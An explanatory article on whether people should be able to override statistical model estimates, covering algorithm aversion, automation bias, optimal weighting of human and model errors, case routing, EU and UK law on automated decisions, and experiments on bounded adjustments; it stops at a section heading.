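# Human oversight of automated statistical estimates: delegating to a model or keeping a person in the loop

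## Statistical estimates and the ways a person can oversee them

Human oversight of automated statistical estimates means having a person check, and sometimes change, the numbers that a formula produces. Banks use such formulas to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, retailers use them to forecast sales, and some universities use them to predict how applicants will do. Under delegation, the organisation uses the formula's number and nobody can change it. With a human in the loop, a person sees each number before it is used and can change it. Neither approach is obviously better, because a person may correct a bad number or spoil a good one. Most of the evidence on which happens more often comes from experiments in which people estimate quantities whose true values the experimenters already know.

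### What an estimate is, and how far off it tends to be

An estimate is a number that a person or a formula gives for an unknown quantity. A statistical estimate comes from a model, meaning any formula that a statistician or a machine-learning program has fitted to past cases. The simplest kind multiplies each known fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

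The x's are the facts, coded as numbers. The b's are the weights, which the fitting procedure chooses to bring the formula as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. More flexible models replace the fixed weight with a curve. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind to forecast hourly bike rentals from six facts about the weather and the time. One extra degree could add many rentals to the forecast at one end of the temperature scale and hardly any at the other.

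Several experiments on oversight share a single forecasting task. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, showed participants short profiles of real American high-school students and asked them to estimate each student's percentile on a standardised maths test (a student at the 60th percentile scored higher than about 60 per cent of those who took it). Each profile holds nine facts, which Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, list in full for their own version of the task, run in Switzerland:

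- the student's race
- the family's socio-economic status, in fifths of the population
- the region of the country
- the job the student hopes to have at age 30
- the highest degree the student expects to earn
- the student's favourite subject
- how many times the student took the PSAT, a practice version of a college entrance test
- whether the student took any Advanced Placement test, which covers college-level material
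- how many of the student's friends are not going to college

The data come from a US government survey that began in 2009. Participants could also use a statistical model, fitted to data from thousands of students, that relied only on the same nine facts. The researchers told them that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

That figure is a mean absolute error, the average distance between estimates and true values. Suppose the model estimates four students' percentiles as 60, 45, 72 and 30, and their real percentiles are 75, 40, 50 and 58. The estimates miss by 15, 5, 22 and 28, an average of 17.5. The measure ignores whether each estimate is too high or too low because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. With their signs, the same four errors are −15, +5, +22 and −28, which average −4 and make mediocre estimates look nearly perfect.

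Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so someone who guessed 50 for every student in the country would miss by 25 on average. With an average error of 17.5, the nine facts therefore remove a bit less than a third of the error of guessing with no information. The errors also vary widely, and a quarter of the estimates that Sele and Chugunova gave their participants missed by 26 percentiles or more. A mean absolute error is in the units of the quantity being estimated, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. The model in the bike-rental experiment missed by about 80 bikes on average, where hourly demand ranged from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190.

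Better statistics would not get rid of most of this. Two students can give the same nine answers and score 40 points apart because one of them had a gifted teacher or a bad night's sleep. The model produces the same estimate for both, and no formula restricted to those nine facts could be right about both. The person who builds the model also adds some arbitrariness. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note that two models with similar overall accuracy can produce different predictions for the same individual. Their field experiment at a selective American college studied admissions decisions rather than numeric estimation. The score beside each application came at random from one of two about equally accurate models. An officer who sees only one score cannot tell whether another reasonable model would have given a higher one.

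### Why delegation is a serious option

The case for giving models the last word despite their errors rests on how people do with the same information. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the studies, about twenty at the time, that had compared statistical prediction with the judgement of clinicians and other trained people. The statistical method equalled or beat the informal judgement in every one. Twenty-five years later, Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, still found no study in which clinical judgement came out ahead when both sides used the same codable information. In his example, a formula built on test scores, grades and the selectivity of the undergraduate college correlated 0.38 with the ratings that psychology graduate students later received from their teachers. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19, though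 only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison. Weighting the three facts equally did better than either, at 0.48. Dietvorst and his co-authors list more fields where formulas have outperformed people, including employee performance, reoffending and product demand, and cite a large review by Grove and colleagues from 2000.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. He illustrates this with a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which expert doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the doctors had coded did.

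The finding covers cases where the person and the formula have "the same codable information". A loan officer who has met the borrower, or a sales manager who knows that a competitor is about to close, has facts that the formula lacks, and the old comparisons don't settle which would predict better in such cases. In medicine, the few studies that directly compared diagnostic prediction rules with doctors' own judgement have rarely found the rules clearly superior. The old comparisons therefore give a strong reason to consider delegating numeric predictions based on recorded facts, but a weaker one as the person's private knowledge grows.

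### Five arrangements, one student

Delegating to a model and keeping a person in the loop are the two extremes, and designers have developed several variations on them. In an invented example, the model's estimate for a student is 58, while a participant going by the nine facts alone would say 70.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Final number | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Estimates from the nine facts and never sees the 58 | 70 | The person |
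| Delegation | Nothing, or only looks | 58 | The model |
| Bounded adjustment, up to 10 percentiles | Sees the 58 and may enter anything from 48 to 68 | 68 | The person, inside limits that the organisation sets around the model's estimate |
| Free adjustment | Sees the 58 and may enter anything | 63 | The person |
| First estimate, then revision | Enters 70, then sees the 58 and may revise | 66 | The person |

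The bound can instead apply to the number of changes. In one condition that Dietvorst and his co-authors tested, participants could overrule the model by any amount, but for only 10 of the 20 students. Our participant could then have entered 70 for this student, using one of the ten changes.

Under free adjustment the participant could choose 70 but ends at 63. This is a guess at typical behaviour, and it reflects anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Small details of the screen may also matter. Sele and Chugunova filled in the model's estimate in advance, so participants could accept it without typing anything, whereas participants in the earlier American experiments had to enter a forecast even when they agreed with the model.

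Psychologists call the last arrangement in the table the judge-advisor system. The person is the judge, and the source of the second number, which may be another person or a model, is the advisor. The system is useful to researchers because it records what the judge thought before the advice arrived. In the table's example, the participant moved 4 of the 12 points between their first estimate of 70 and the advice of 58, so the weight of advice is one third. Under free adjustment, nobody can calculate this weight because the participant never records the 70. The same sequence works for tasks without numbers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify a military target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. Because this is a classification task, an answer can only stay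 the same or change, so researchers cannot observe partial movement towards the advice.

### Using the model, and using its number

The arrangements in the table all apply to people who have agreed to take part or have no choice. In many experiments and some workplaces, people can refuse to use the model. Uptake is the share of people who choose the model when they could refuse it, and reliance is how far a final estimate follows the model's. These are separate measures, but studies often conflate them.

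Participants in the condition that Dietvorst and his co-authors call "can't-change" could delegate to the model but did not have to. They first chose whether only the model's estimates or only their own would count, and those who refused the model made all 20 forecasts without seeing its estimates. The bounded conditions opened with the same kind of choice. The "use-freely" condition did not, and everybody in it saw the model's estimate and could ignore it. A difference in accuracy between "can't-change" and "use-freely" may therefore come from who agreed to use the model, what people did with its estimates, or both.

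Letting people adjust a model's estimates can reduce a group's average error even when the adjustments make those estimates worse, because more people may agree to use the model. In an invented example, the model's average error is 17.5 and that of people working alone is 25. If half the group refuses a model they cannot adjust, the group's average error is 21.25. If 80 per cent accept the model when they can make small changes, but those changes raise their average error to 18.5, the group's average falls to 19.8. The error is one point higher than the unadjusted model's among those who use it, but almost a point and a half lower across the whole group. If staff had to use the model either way, the same changes would only raise the group's average error, from 17.5 to 18.5.

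People who choose the model would probably have stayed close to its estimates anyway, and Dietvorst and his co-authors acknowledge that this selection weakens their comparisons of users across conditions. In their third experiment, they addressed it by randomly assigning people to a way of working for the first ten forecasts, with no option to forecast alone. Sele and Chugunova had participants choose, before each block of five students, between estimates from the model and estimates from another participant. In the human-in-the-loop condition, a lottery gave participants the source they had not chosen 40 per cent of the time, which lets the researchers compare people who wanted a source with people who were only assigned it. "Uptake" in their study is a preference for the model over another person's estimate, while in Dietvorst's experiments it is a preference for the model over one's own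 judgement, so the two percentages are not comparable.

### Two opposite failures

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use a model even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people who had watched a model forecast, and so had seen it err, became less willing to use it, even when they had also watched it outperform a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Those who had no information about the model's performance mostly chose to use it, so the aversion is to a model that people know to be imperfect, which is why the warning about 17.5 percentiles matters in the student task.

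Later writers use the term more loosely, for almost any preference for people over machines, and in that sense aversion is far from universal. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, on when people prefer AI to humans. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. A maths score is harder to classify because it is a plain number that describes a person.

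Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which a person follows a model's output so closely that its errors go uncorrected. Kahn and colleagues describe people who monitor a system less than its accuracy or the importance of the task warrants. They distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong output. Numeric estimation mostly allows errors of commission, because the model always supplies a number. The term has also entered law. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

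Both definitions include a comparison that is easy to overlook. It is sensible to reject a model that is worse than one's own judgement, and to accept an estimate that one has no grounds to doubt. Suppose the student with the estimate of 58 really scored at the 85th percentile. A participant who accepted the 58 made a large error, but they saw the same nine facts that the model used, and perhaps nothing in those facts pointed to 85. A teacher who had watched the student win a maths competition and still accepted the 58 would be a much clearer case of automation bias.

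Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias and aversion as distinct failures rather than opposite ends of one scale. In their account, strong automation bias rules out aversion, but a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse. This seems right for one person judging one output, but an organisation can have both failures, because aversion is easiest to see when people are free to refuse the model, and automation bias can appear only once they have seen its estimate. The same staff might avoid a forecasting tool while it is optional and approve its estimates without checking them once it is compulsory.

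## Deciding whether a person should be able to change the estimate

The choice between delegating to a model and keeping a person in the loop depends first on how much the person could improve the model's estimate. In principle, this can be worked out with a short calculation, which also explains much of what experiments have found.

### How much weight a person's estimate deserves

Suppose a model and a person estimate the same quantity and neither is biased, meaning each one's errors average zero over many cases. Let sm be the spread of the model's errors and sh the spread of the person's, where spread is the standard deviation, or the square root of the average squared error. Spread gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error does, and for bell-shaped errors the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the spread. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors. When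 r = 0, the person's error on a student doesn't help predict the model's, and when r = 1, the two errors are exactly proportional.

If the final estimate gives weight w to the person and 1 − w to the model, the square of its error spread is

w²·sh² + (1 − w)²·sm² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sm·sh

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives

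2w·sh² − 2(1 − w)·sm² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·sm·sh = 0

and collecting the terms in w gives

w = (sm² − r·sm·sh) / (sm² + sh² − 2r·sm·sh)

When the errors are independent, r is zero and the weight on the person is sm² / (sm² + sh²). Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derived this simpler version for a judge who receives advice, in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. If the advisor's squared error spread is 1 and the judge's is 3, the advice should get 75 per cent of the weight.

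Now take a model with a spread of 20 percentiles, a person with a spread of 28, and a correlation of 0.5. The top of the fraction is 400 − 280 = 120 and the bottom is 400 + 784 − 560 = 624, so the person deserves a weight of 0.19. The combined estimate then has a spread of 19.4, which is barely better than the model's 20. A plain average of the two has a spread of 20.9, which is worse than leaving the model alone. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

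| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Spread at the best weight | Spread of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 16.3 | 17.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 20.0 | 22.3 |

The person's accuracy is the same in every row. At a correlation of zero, combining the person's estimate with the model's cuts the model's error by almost a fifth, even though the person is much less accurate. At 0.71, the person's estimate adds nothing. The numerator of the fraction reaches zero when r = sm/sh, here 20/28. Above that point, the best weight on the person's estimate is negative, so the ideal final estimate would move away from whatever the person said. No office works that way, so in practice the person's estimate doesn't help at those correlations.

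Suppose a model makes the best possible use of the nine facts about each student, so that its remaining errors come only from things those facts don't reveal. A participant who sees the same nine facts shares all of those errors and adds others unrelated to the model's. The covariance of the two sets of errors (the correlation multiplied by both spreads) is then sm², so the correlation is sm²/(sm·sh), or sm/sh. This is the threshold at which the best weight on the participant's estimate reaches zero. Real models fall short of this ideal, and a person may notice a combination of facts that a simple formula treats badly. But a large weight has to come from information the model lacks, so comparing the accuracy of the person and the model isn't enough to decide whether to delegate.

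The person also has to use roughly the right weight. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, any weight on the person between 0 and 0.38 improves on the model, and a higher weight makes the estimate worse than the model's. Bednarik and Schultze examined judges who misjudge their own ability relative to the advisor's, including one who overrates it threefold. In the same example, that judge would put a weight of 0.60 on their own estimate. The final spread would be 18.7 if the errors were independent, which is still better than the model alone, but 22.0 at a correlation of 0.5, which is worse.

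A person can also judge both abilities correctly and still overlook the overlap. They would then use 0.34, the weight for independent errors, and end up with a spread of 19.8, which leaves less than half of an already small gain. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect. People treat a model's recommendation as independent of their own information although both rest on shared evidence. In their theory, the amount of overlap helps determine whether combining people and models improves on either alone or does harm.

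An organisation can estimate all three quantities from a few hundred past cases for which it has the model's estimate, the person's estimate and the true value. The person must have made their estimate before seeing the model's, because otherwise anchoring will increase the correlation. If either set of errors has a clear bias, the analyst should first subtract the average error from that set.

### What happens when people have the last word

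Many experiments show how much people add in practice, whereas the formula describes what they could add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how people did alone, how the model did alone, and how the two did together. These experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

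On average, combinations of people and models performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is the one that matters to somebody choosing between delegation and a human in the loop, because they have the option to delegate. Many evaluations make only the first, so a vendor can truthfully report that its tool improves staff performance even when the tool alone would have performed better.

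The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the model, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46), but when the model alone did better than people, the combination did worse than the model (g = −0.54). One of the included papers used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the model was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the model 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the model was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with the model 90 per cent.

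Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A simpler reason follows from the weighting formula, and both may apply. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of these systems, and people who habitually rely on their own judgement will do well where it is strong and make the result worse where it is weak.

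It is less certain how far this carries over to numeric estimates, because about 85 per cent of the effect sizes come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. The studies also vary enormously, and the factors the review examined explain only part of the variation. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. Still, the student-score task resembles the unfavourable half of the split, and Sele and Chugunova found that people's adjustments lowered accuracy in that task.

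The most interesting challenge to the pessimistic reading is that participants had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis for opportunities to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 papers told participants the correct answer after each case. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got this feedback, so the comparison is correlational, and Berger and colleagues present it that way.

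Even if the effect is real, its value depends on what people learn. In three studies with detailed enough records, participants learned over time to follow a model that was better than they were, provided the task gave them usable signals. That helps an organisation that has to keep a person in the loop, but one that is free to delegate could have got the same result on the first day by delegating. Learning is more useful where people can discover which cases they handle better than the model, and for that they need to see outcomes quickly. A bike-rental manager sees the true number within the hour, while a loan officer may wait years for a default.

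Newer models don't seem to have changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, mostly covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier review. It also found that people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

### Sending each case to the model or to a person

The formula uses the same weight for every case, but a person's private knowledge usually varies from case to case. A teacher may have nothing to add about most students but know something decisive about two. An organisation can therefore delegate some cases entirely to the model and leave others entirely to a person.

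The best evidence for this comes from radiology, where the estimates are probabilities. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and use a slider to give the probability that the patient had each of several conditions. Some readings came with a model's probability, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The model used only the image, not the history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

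Seeing the clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the model's probability did not significantly improve their estimates on average, although the model was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards it. The probability improved their estimates when it indicated that a condition was very likely absent, and made them worse when it was in the uncertain middle range.

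To explain this, the researchers fitted a rule for how radiologists combine evidence. It works with the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the model) + d × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and "evidence from the model" includes only what the model adds to the radiologist's own reading. The fitted values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the model far too little weight. In the best-fitting version of the rule, they also treated everything from the model as new, which is the correlation neglect described in the previous calculation.

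Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates this patient's probability at 20 per cent. The model then shows 30 per cent. Because that is above the usual rate, the radiologist treats it as further evidence of disease and, with the fitted weights, raises the estimate to about 30 per cent. But the model's estimate may already reflect the same shadow, in which case the radiologist has counted it twice. In the experiment, when the model's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised their estimates where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

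Agarwal and his co-authors then calculated who should read each case, given the model's probability, the cost of a missed diagnosis and about $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the model should decide almost all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, usually without seeing the model's number. These results are calculated from the experimental data, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the hard cases.

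A later experiment put such a policy into practice, on a classification task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true, with the help of a model's probability. They first measured how often people were right at each level of that probability. When the model was at 50 per cent, and so no better than a coin toss, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it was confident, people who could see its answer still did worse than the answer itself. The rule that follows is to let the model decide whenever it alone would be right more often than a person who can see its probability, which here meant below about 33 per cent and above about 69 per cent. With new participants, the researchers then compared several arrangements:

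| Arrangement | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the model | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the model's probability | 72.3% |
| The model decides everything | 73.3% |
| The model decides the cases it is confident about; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| The same split, but people see the model's probability | 74.9% |

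Sorting cases between the model and people beat full delegation by 1.6 points. Showing people the model's probability on their share of the cases added a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. But when people had to decide every case, seeing the probability added 3.5 points, so an organisation that can't delegate still has good reason to show its staff the model's probabilities.

The division of labour also needs to be recalculated when the model changes. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers redid the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people were still the better choice for 13.9 per cent of statements, but their advantage was so small that dividing the statements between people and the model barely improved on giving them all to the model.

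Both experiments sorted cases by the model's own probability, which shows how sure the model is. A sales forecast or a predicted test score has no such signal, so the organisation has to sort by something else that it knows in advance. In an invented example, a retailer's model misses weekly demand by an average of 12 units in ordinary weeks and 40 in weeks with a local festival, while store managers miss by 18 and 25. If one week in ten has a festival, the average error is 14.8 units if the model makes every forecast and 18.7 if managers do. It falls to 13.3 if the model forecasts ordinary weeks and managers forecast festival weeks. This rule works because the calendar identifies festivals beforehand, whereas a category that people can identify only after seeing the error can't be used for sorting.

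The person can also decide which cases go to the model. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) analyse a person who hands over a whole type of case whenever they expect the model to do better on that type, and who doesn't review what it does. They find that the model with the best overall accuracy may be a poor choice for this kind of delegation.

In an example I made up, a traveller has to estimate the most that a flight is worth paying for. Trips are personal or business, in low or high season, and all four combinations are equally common. For personal trips the right answer is $100 in low season and $200 in high season; for business trips it is $400 and $300. The traveller knows the type of trip but not the season, so they say $150 or $350 and always miss by $50. The model is given only the season. Its most accurate answer overall is $250 in both seasons,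 which misses by $100 on average, so the traveller never uses it. If the designer instead builds the model for personal trips alone, it answers $100 in low season and $200 in high season. This is far off for business trips, but the traveller still estimates those and uses the model only for personal trips, so the average miss falls from $50 to $25.

The result assumes that the traveller knows how well the model does on each type of trip. Greenwood and her co-authors also prove that finding the best such model is computationally intractable in general, though efficient methods exist for several broad classes of problem. The modest lesson for practitioners is to refit and evaluate the model on the cases people hand over, once it is clear which those are.

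### What the law allows

The most accurate arrangement may be unlawful if the estimate concerns a person. The rules below apply to matters such as credit, jobs and education, but not to forecasts of bike rentals or stock.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

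The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a university whose system recommends which applicants to admit. If an employee makes the final decision, Article 22 does not apply. An organisation could then appoint somebody to approve every output without looking. To prevent this, guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

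On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR harder still to avoid, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a calculated probability that a person will meet their payments. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This is the most important of the rulings for anyone designing an oversight arrangement, because it concerns a statistical estimate alone. A bank employee's formal power to depart from the score isn't enough to avoid Article 22 if the score determines the outcome in practice.

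Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a person takes the final decision, but only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or determine admission to education. The people overseeing such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system. A design that lets no one change an estimate is hard to reconcile with these requirements.

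Laux describes how, during the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere where doing so would increase risk or harm performance. The adopted text has no such clause, so the Act does not excuse an organisation from providing an override even if overrides make the estimates worse. As published in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so an organisation should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to it.

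The UK has moved towards permitting more delegation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. These define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement and reserve the strict prohibition mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Other significant decisions may be fully automated if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

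### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

These laws do not assume that a person will always improve the estimate. Laux lists other purposes that writers and legislators give for human oversight, including legitimacy, accountability, dignity and public trust. Accuracy experiments can't refute these purposes, but they can measure how much accuracy is lost in pursuing them. In the fact-checking experiment, having people decide every case with the model's help was 2.6 points less accurate than the best arrangement. A society might reasonably accept that loss for decisions about bail but not for decisions about stock levels.

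The trust argument is the weakest of these. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted a system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. If that human can't tell good estimates from bad ones, the trust is misplaced, and the reassurance leaves the person affected worse off.

Accountability is a better reason, but it doesn't necessarily require a person who can change each estimate before it is used. Laux distinguishes first-degree oversight, in which a person can change the original decision, from second-degree oversight, in which someone reviews and corrects it afterwards. An organisation that delegates can still name a manager who answers for the model, audit its errors and hear appeals. By contrast, a clerk who approves 300 scores a day takes the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

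Letting people contest an estimate can also make it more accurate. A borrower who appeals may show that an unpaid debt on file belongs to somebody with the same name, and an applicant may explain that a bad school year coincided with an illness. The model had neither fact, so a person's correction deserves a large weight in these cases. But appeals are biased, because people challenge estimates that hurt them and rarely those that help them. A reviewer who sees only appeals will raise many scores, lower almost none, and learn nothing about the applicants whom the model overrated.

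## Choosing how much of the estimate people may change

An organisation that lets people change a model's estimates can cap the size of each change, cap the number of changes, or set no limit. If people can also refuse the model and make their own estimates, this choice affects how many of them accept the model as well as how far they change its estimates. Refusal is common. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31 per cent used statistical formulas to make clinical predictions.

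### How little control it takes

The best evidence comes from the student-score task. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentiles of 20 students for a bonus of up to $5, which shrank as their average error grew. Participants were told that the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, which would have earned $2. The second experiment, with 816 people recruited online and a bonus of up to 50 cents, varied how much participants could change the model's estimates.

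| Experiment | What people could do to the model's estimates | Chose the model | Average change by those who used it, in percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 32% | – |
| First | Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 |
| First | Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% | 5.3 |
| First | Change all of them freely | No choice offered | 8.2 |
| Second | Nothing | 47% | – |
| Second | Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
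| Second | Change each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Second | Change each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

Cutting the limit on how far people could adjust the model's estimate from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on how many chose to use the model. A supplementary experiment found the same when the limit applied to the number of changes. People seem to want some control over the result but not to mind how much, at least between 2 and 10 percentiles. The experiments did not test limits of 1 or 20 percentiles, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that uptake might differ there.

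People also left much of the permitted range unused. Those with a limit of 10 moved the estimates by 5 on average, while those with a limit of 5 moved them by 2.6. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect people with the lower limit to reach it most of the time. Perhaps people take the limit as a hint about how large a reasonable change is, and move by some fraction of it. If so, an organisation that sets a generous limit to be safe may get larger changes from people who had no particular reason to make them.

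People want control over forecasts from other people as well as from machines. In another supplementary experiment, with about 2,000 people, some participants could use the model's forecasts and others could use a previous participant's. The researchers gave both sources the same average error of 17.5 percentiles. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake of the model's from 46 to 69 per cent and uptake of the person's from 21 to 41 per cent. The odds of acceptance rose by a factor of about 2.6 in both cases. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, offers a possible reason: people care more about being right than about keeping their expected error small. Someone who thinks that way will dislike committing to a number that is almost certainly somewhat wrong, and a small adjustment leaves a chance of getting the exact answer.

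### What small changes cost

Changing an estimate can't raise or lower its error by more than the size of the change. If people may change each of the model's estimates by at most 2 percentiles, they can therefore raise or lower the average error by at most 2 percentiles.

The usual cost is far below this maximum. Suppose a person has no useful information and moves each estimate by a fixed amount, up or down at random. If the model is 30 percentiles too low, a change of 5 makes the error 25 or 35, which still averages 30. The change does harm only when the model's estimate was already within 5 percentiles of the truth. Larger changes do harm more often, and by more each time, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the change. For a model with bell-shaped errors that average 17.5 percentiles, the figures are:

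| Size of each random change | Added average error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.8 |

Small uninformed changes add almost no error, so an organisation can tolerate many of them if doing so prevents the occasional change of 20 or 30 points. Capping the size of changes also works better than asking staff to make fewer, because a few large changes cause most of the added error.

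### When people cannot refuse

For the first ten forecasts in Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, participants could not choose whether to use the model. Half of the 818 participants had to use its estimates unchanged, a quarter could change each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Forecasts were most accurate when the estimates were left unchanged and least accurate when participants could change them freely. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, and it was worth about one cent in bonus pay.

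People who had to accept the model's estimates were less satisfied with the process than either of the other groups, while people with a limit of 10 on their changes were as satisfied as people with no limit. An organisation that already requires staff to use a model could therefore keep them content, with little loss of accuracy, by letting them make small adjustments.

Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. They could work alone, use the model unchanged, or adjust it, and the researchers varied whether the adjustable option had a limit. More than 80 per cent of every group chose to use the model in some form. The errors in this second round were:

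| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with free changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Because people picked their own method, the table partly reflects who picked what. Those choices don't explain the advantage of the limit, because the limited option was offered at random, and everyone offered it did better as a group than everyone offered free adjustment. The small gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, so the limited changes had no measurable effect.

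Experience with adjusting the estimates also made people more willing to delegate. Of those who had been able to change the estimates in the first round, 30 per cent chose the unchanged model for the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to use it. This might be a reason to let people adjust the estimates for a trial period before full delegation. However, the people in the forced group had made no forecasts of their own, so they couldn't learn from the feedback how badly they would have done alone, which may explain part of the difference.

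These figures give a rough rule for when control pays. Let u be the share of people who accept a model they can't change, v the share who accept one they can, D the gap between the average error of people working alone and that of the model, and c the error that people's changes add. Without control, the group's average error exceeds the model's by (1 − u)D. With control, it exceeds the model's by vc + (1 − v)D. Control therefore makes the group more accurate when

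c < D × (v − u) / v

Based on the second-round errors, D is about 6.3 percentiles. With the uptake from the second experiment, 47 and 70 per cent, people's changes could increase error by as much as 2.1 percentiles before they cancelled the benefit. Limited changes added no measurable error, while free changes added about 2 percentiles, which would cancel nearly all the gain at that level of uptake. If nobody can refuse the model, u and v are both 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so letting people change the estimates improves accuracy only if their changes reduce error.

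### Bike rentals and the missing refusers

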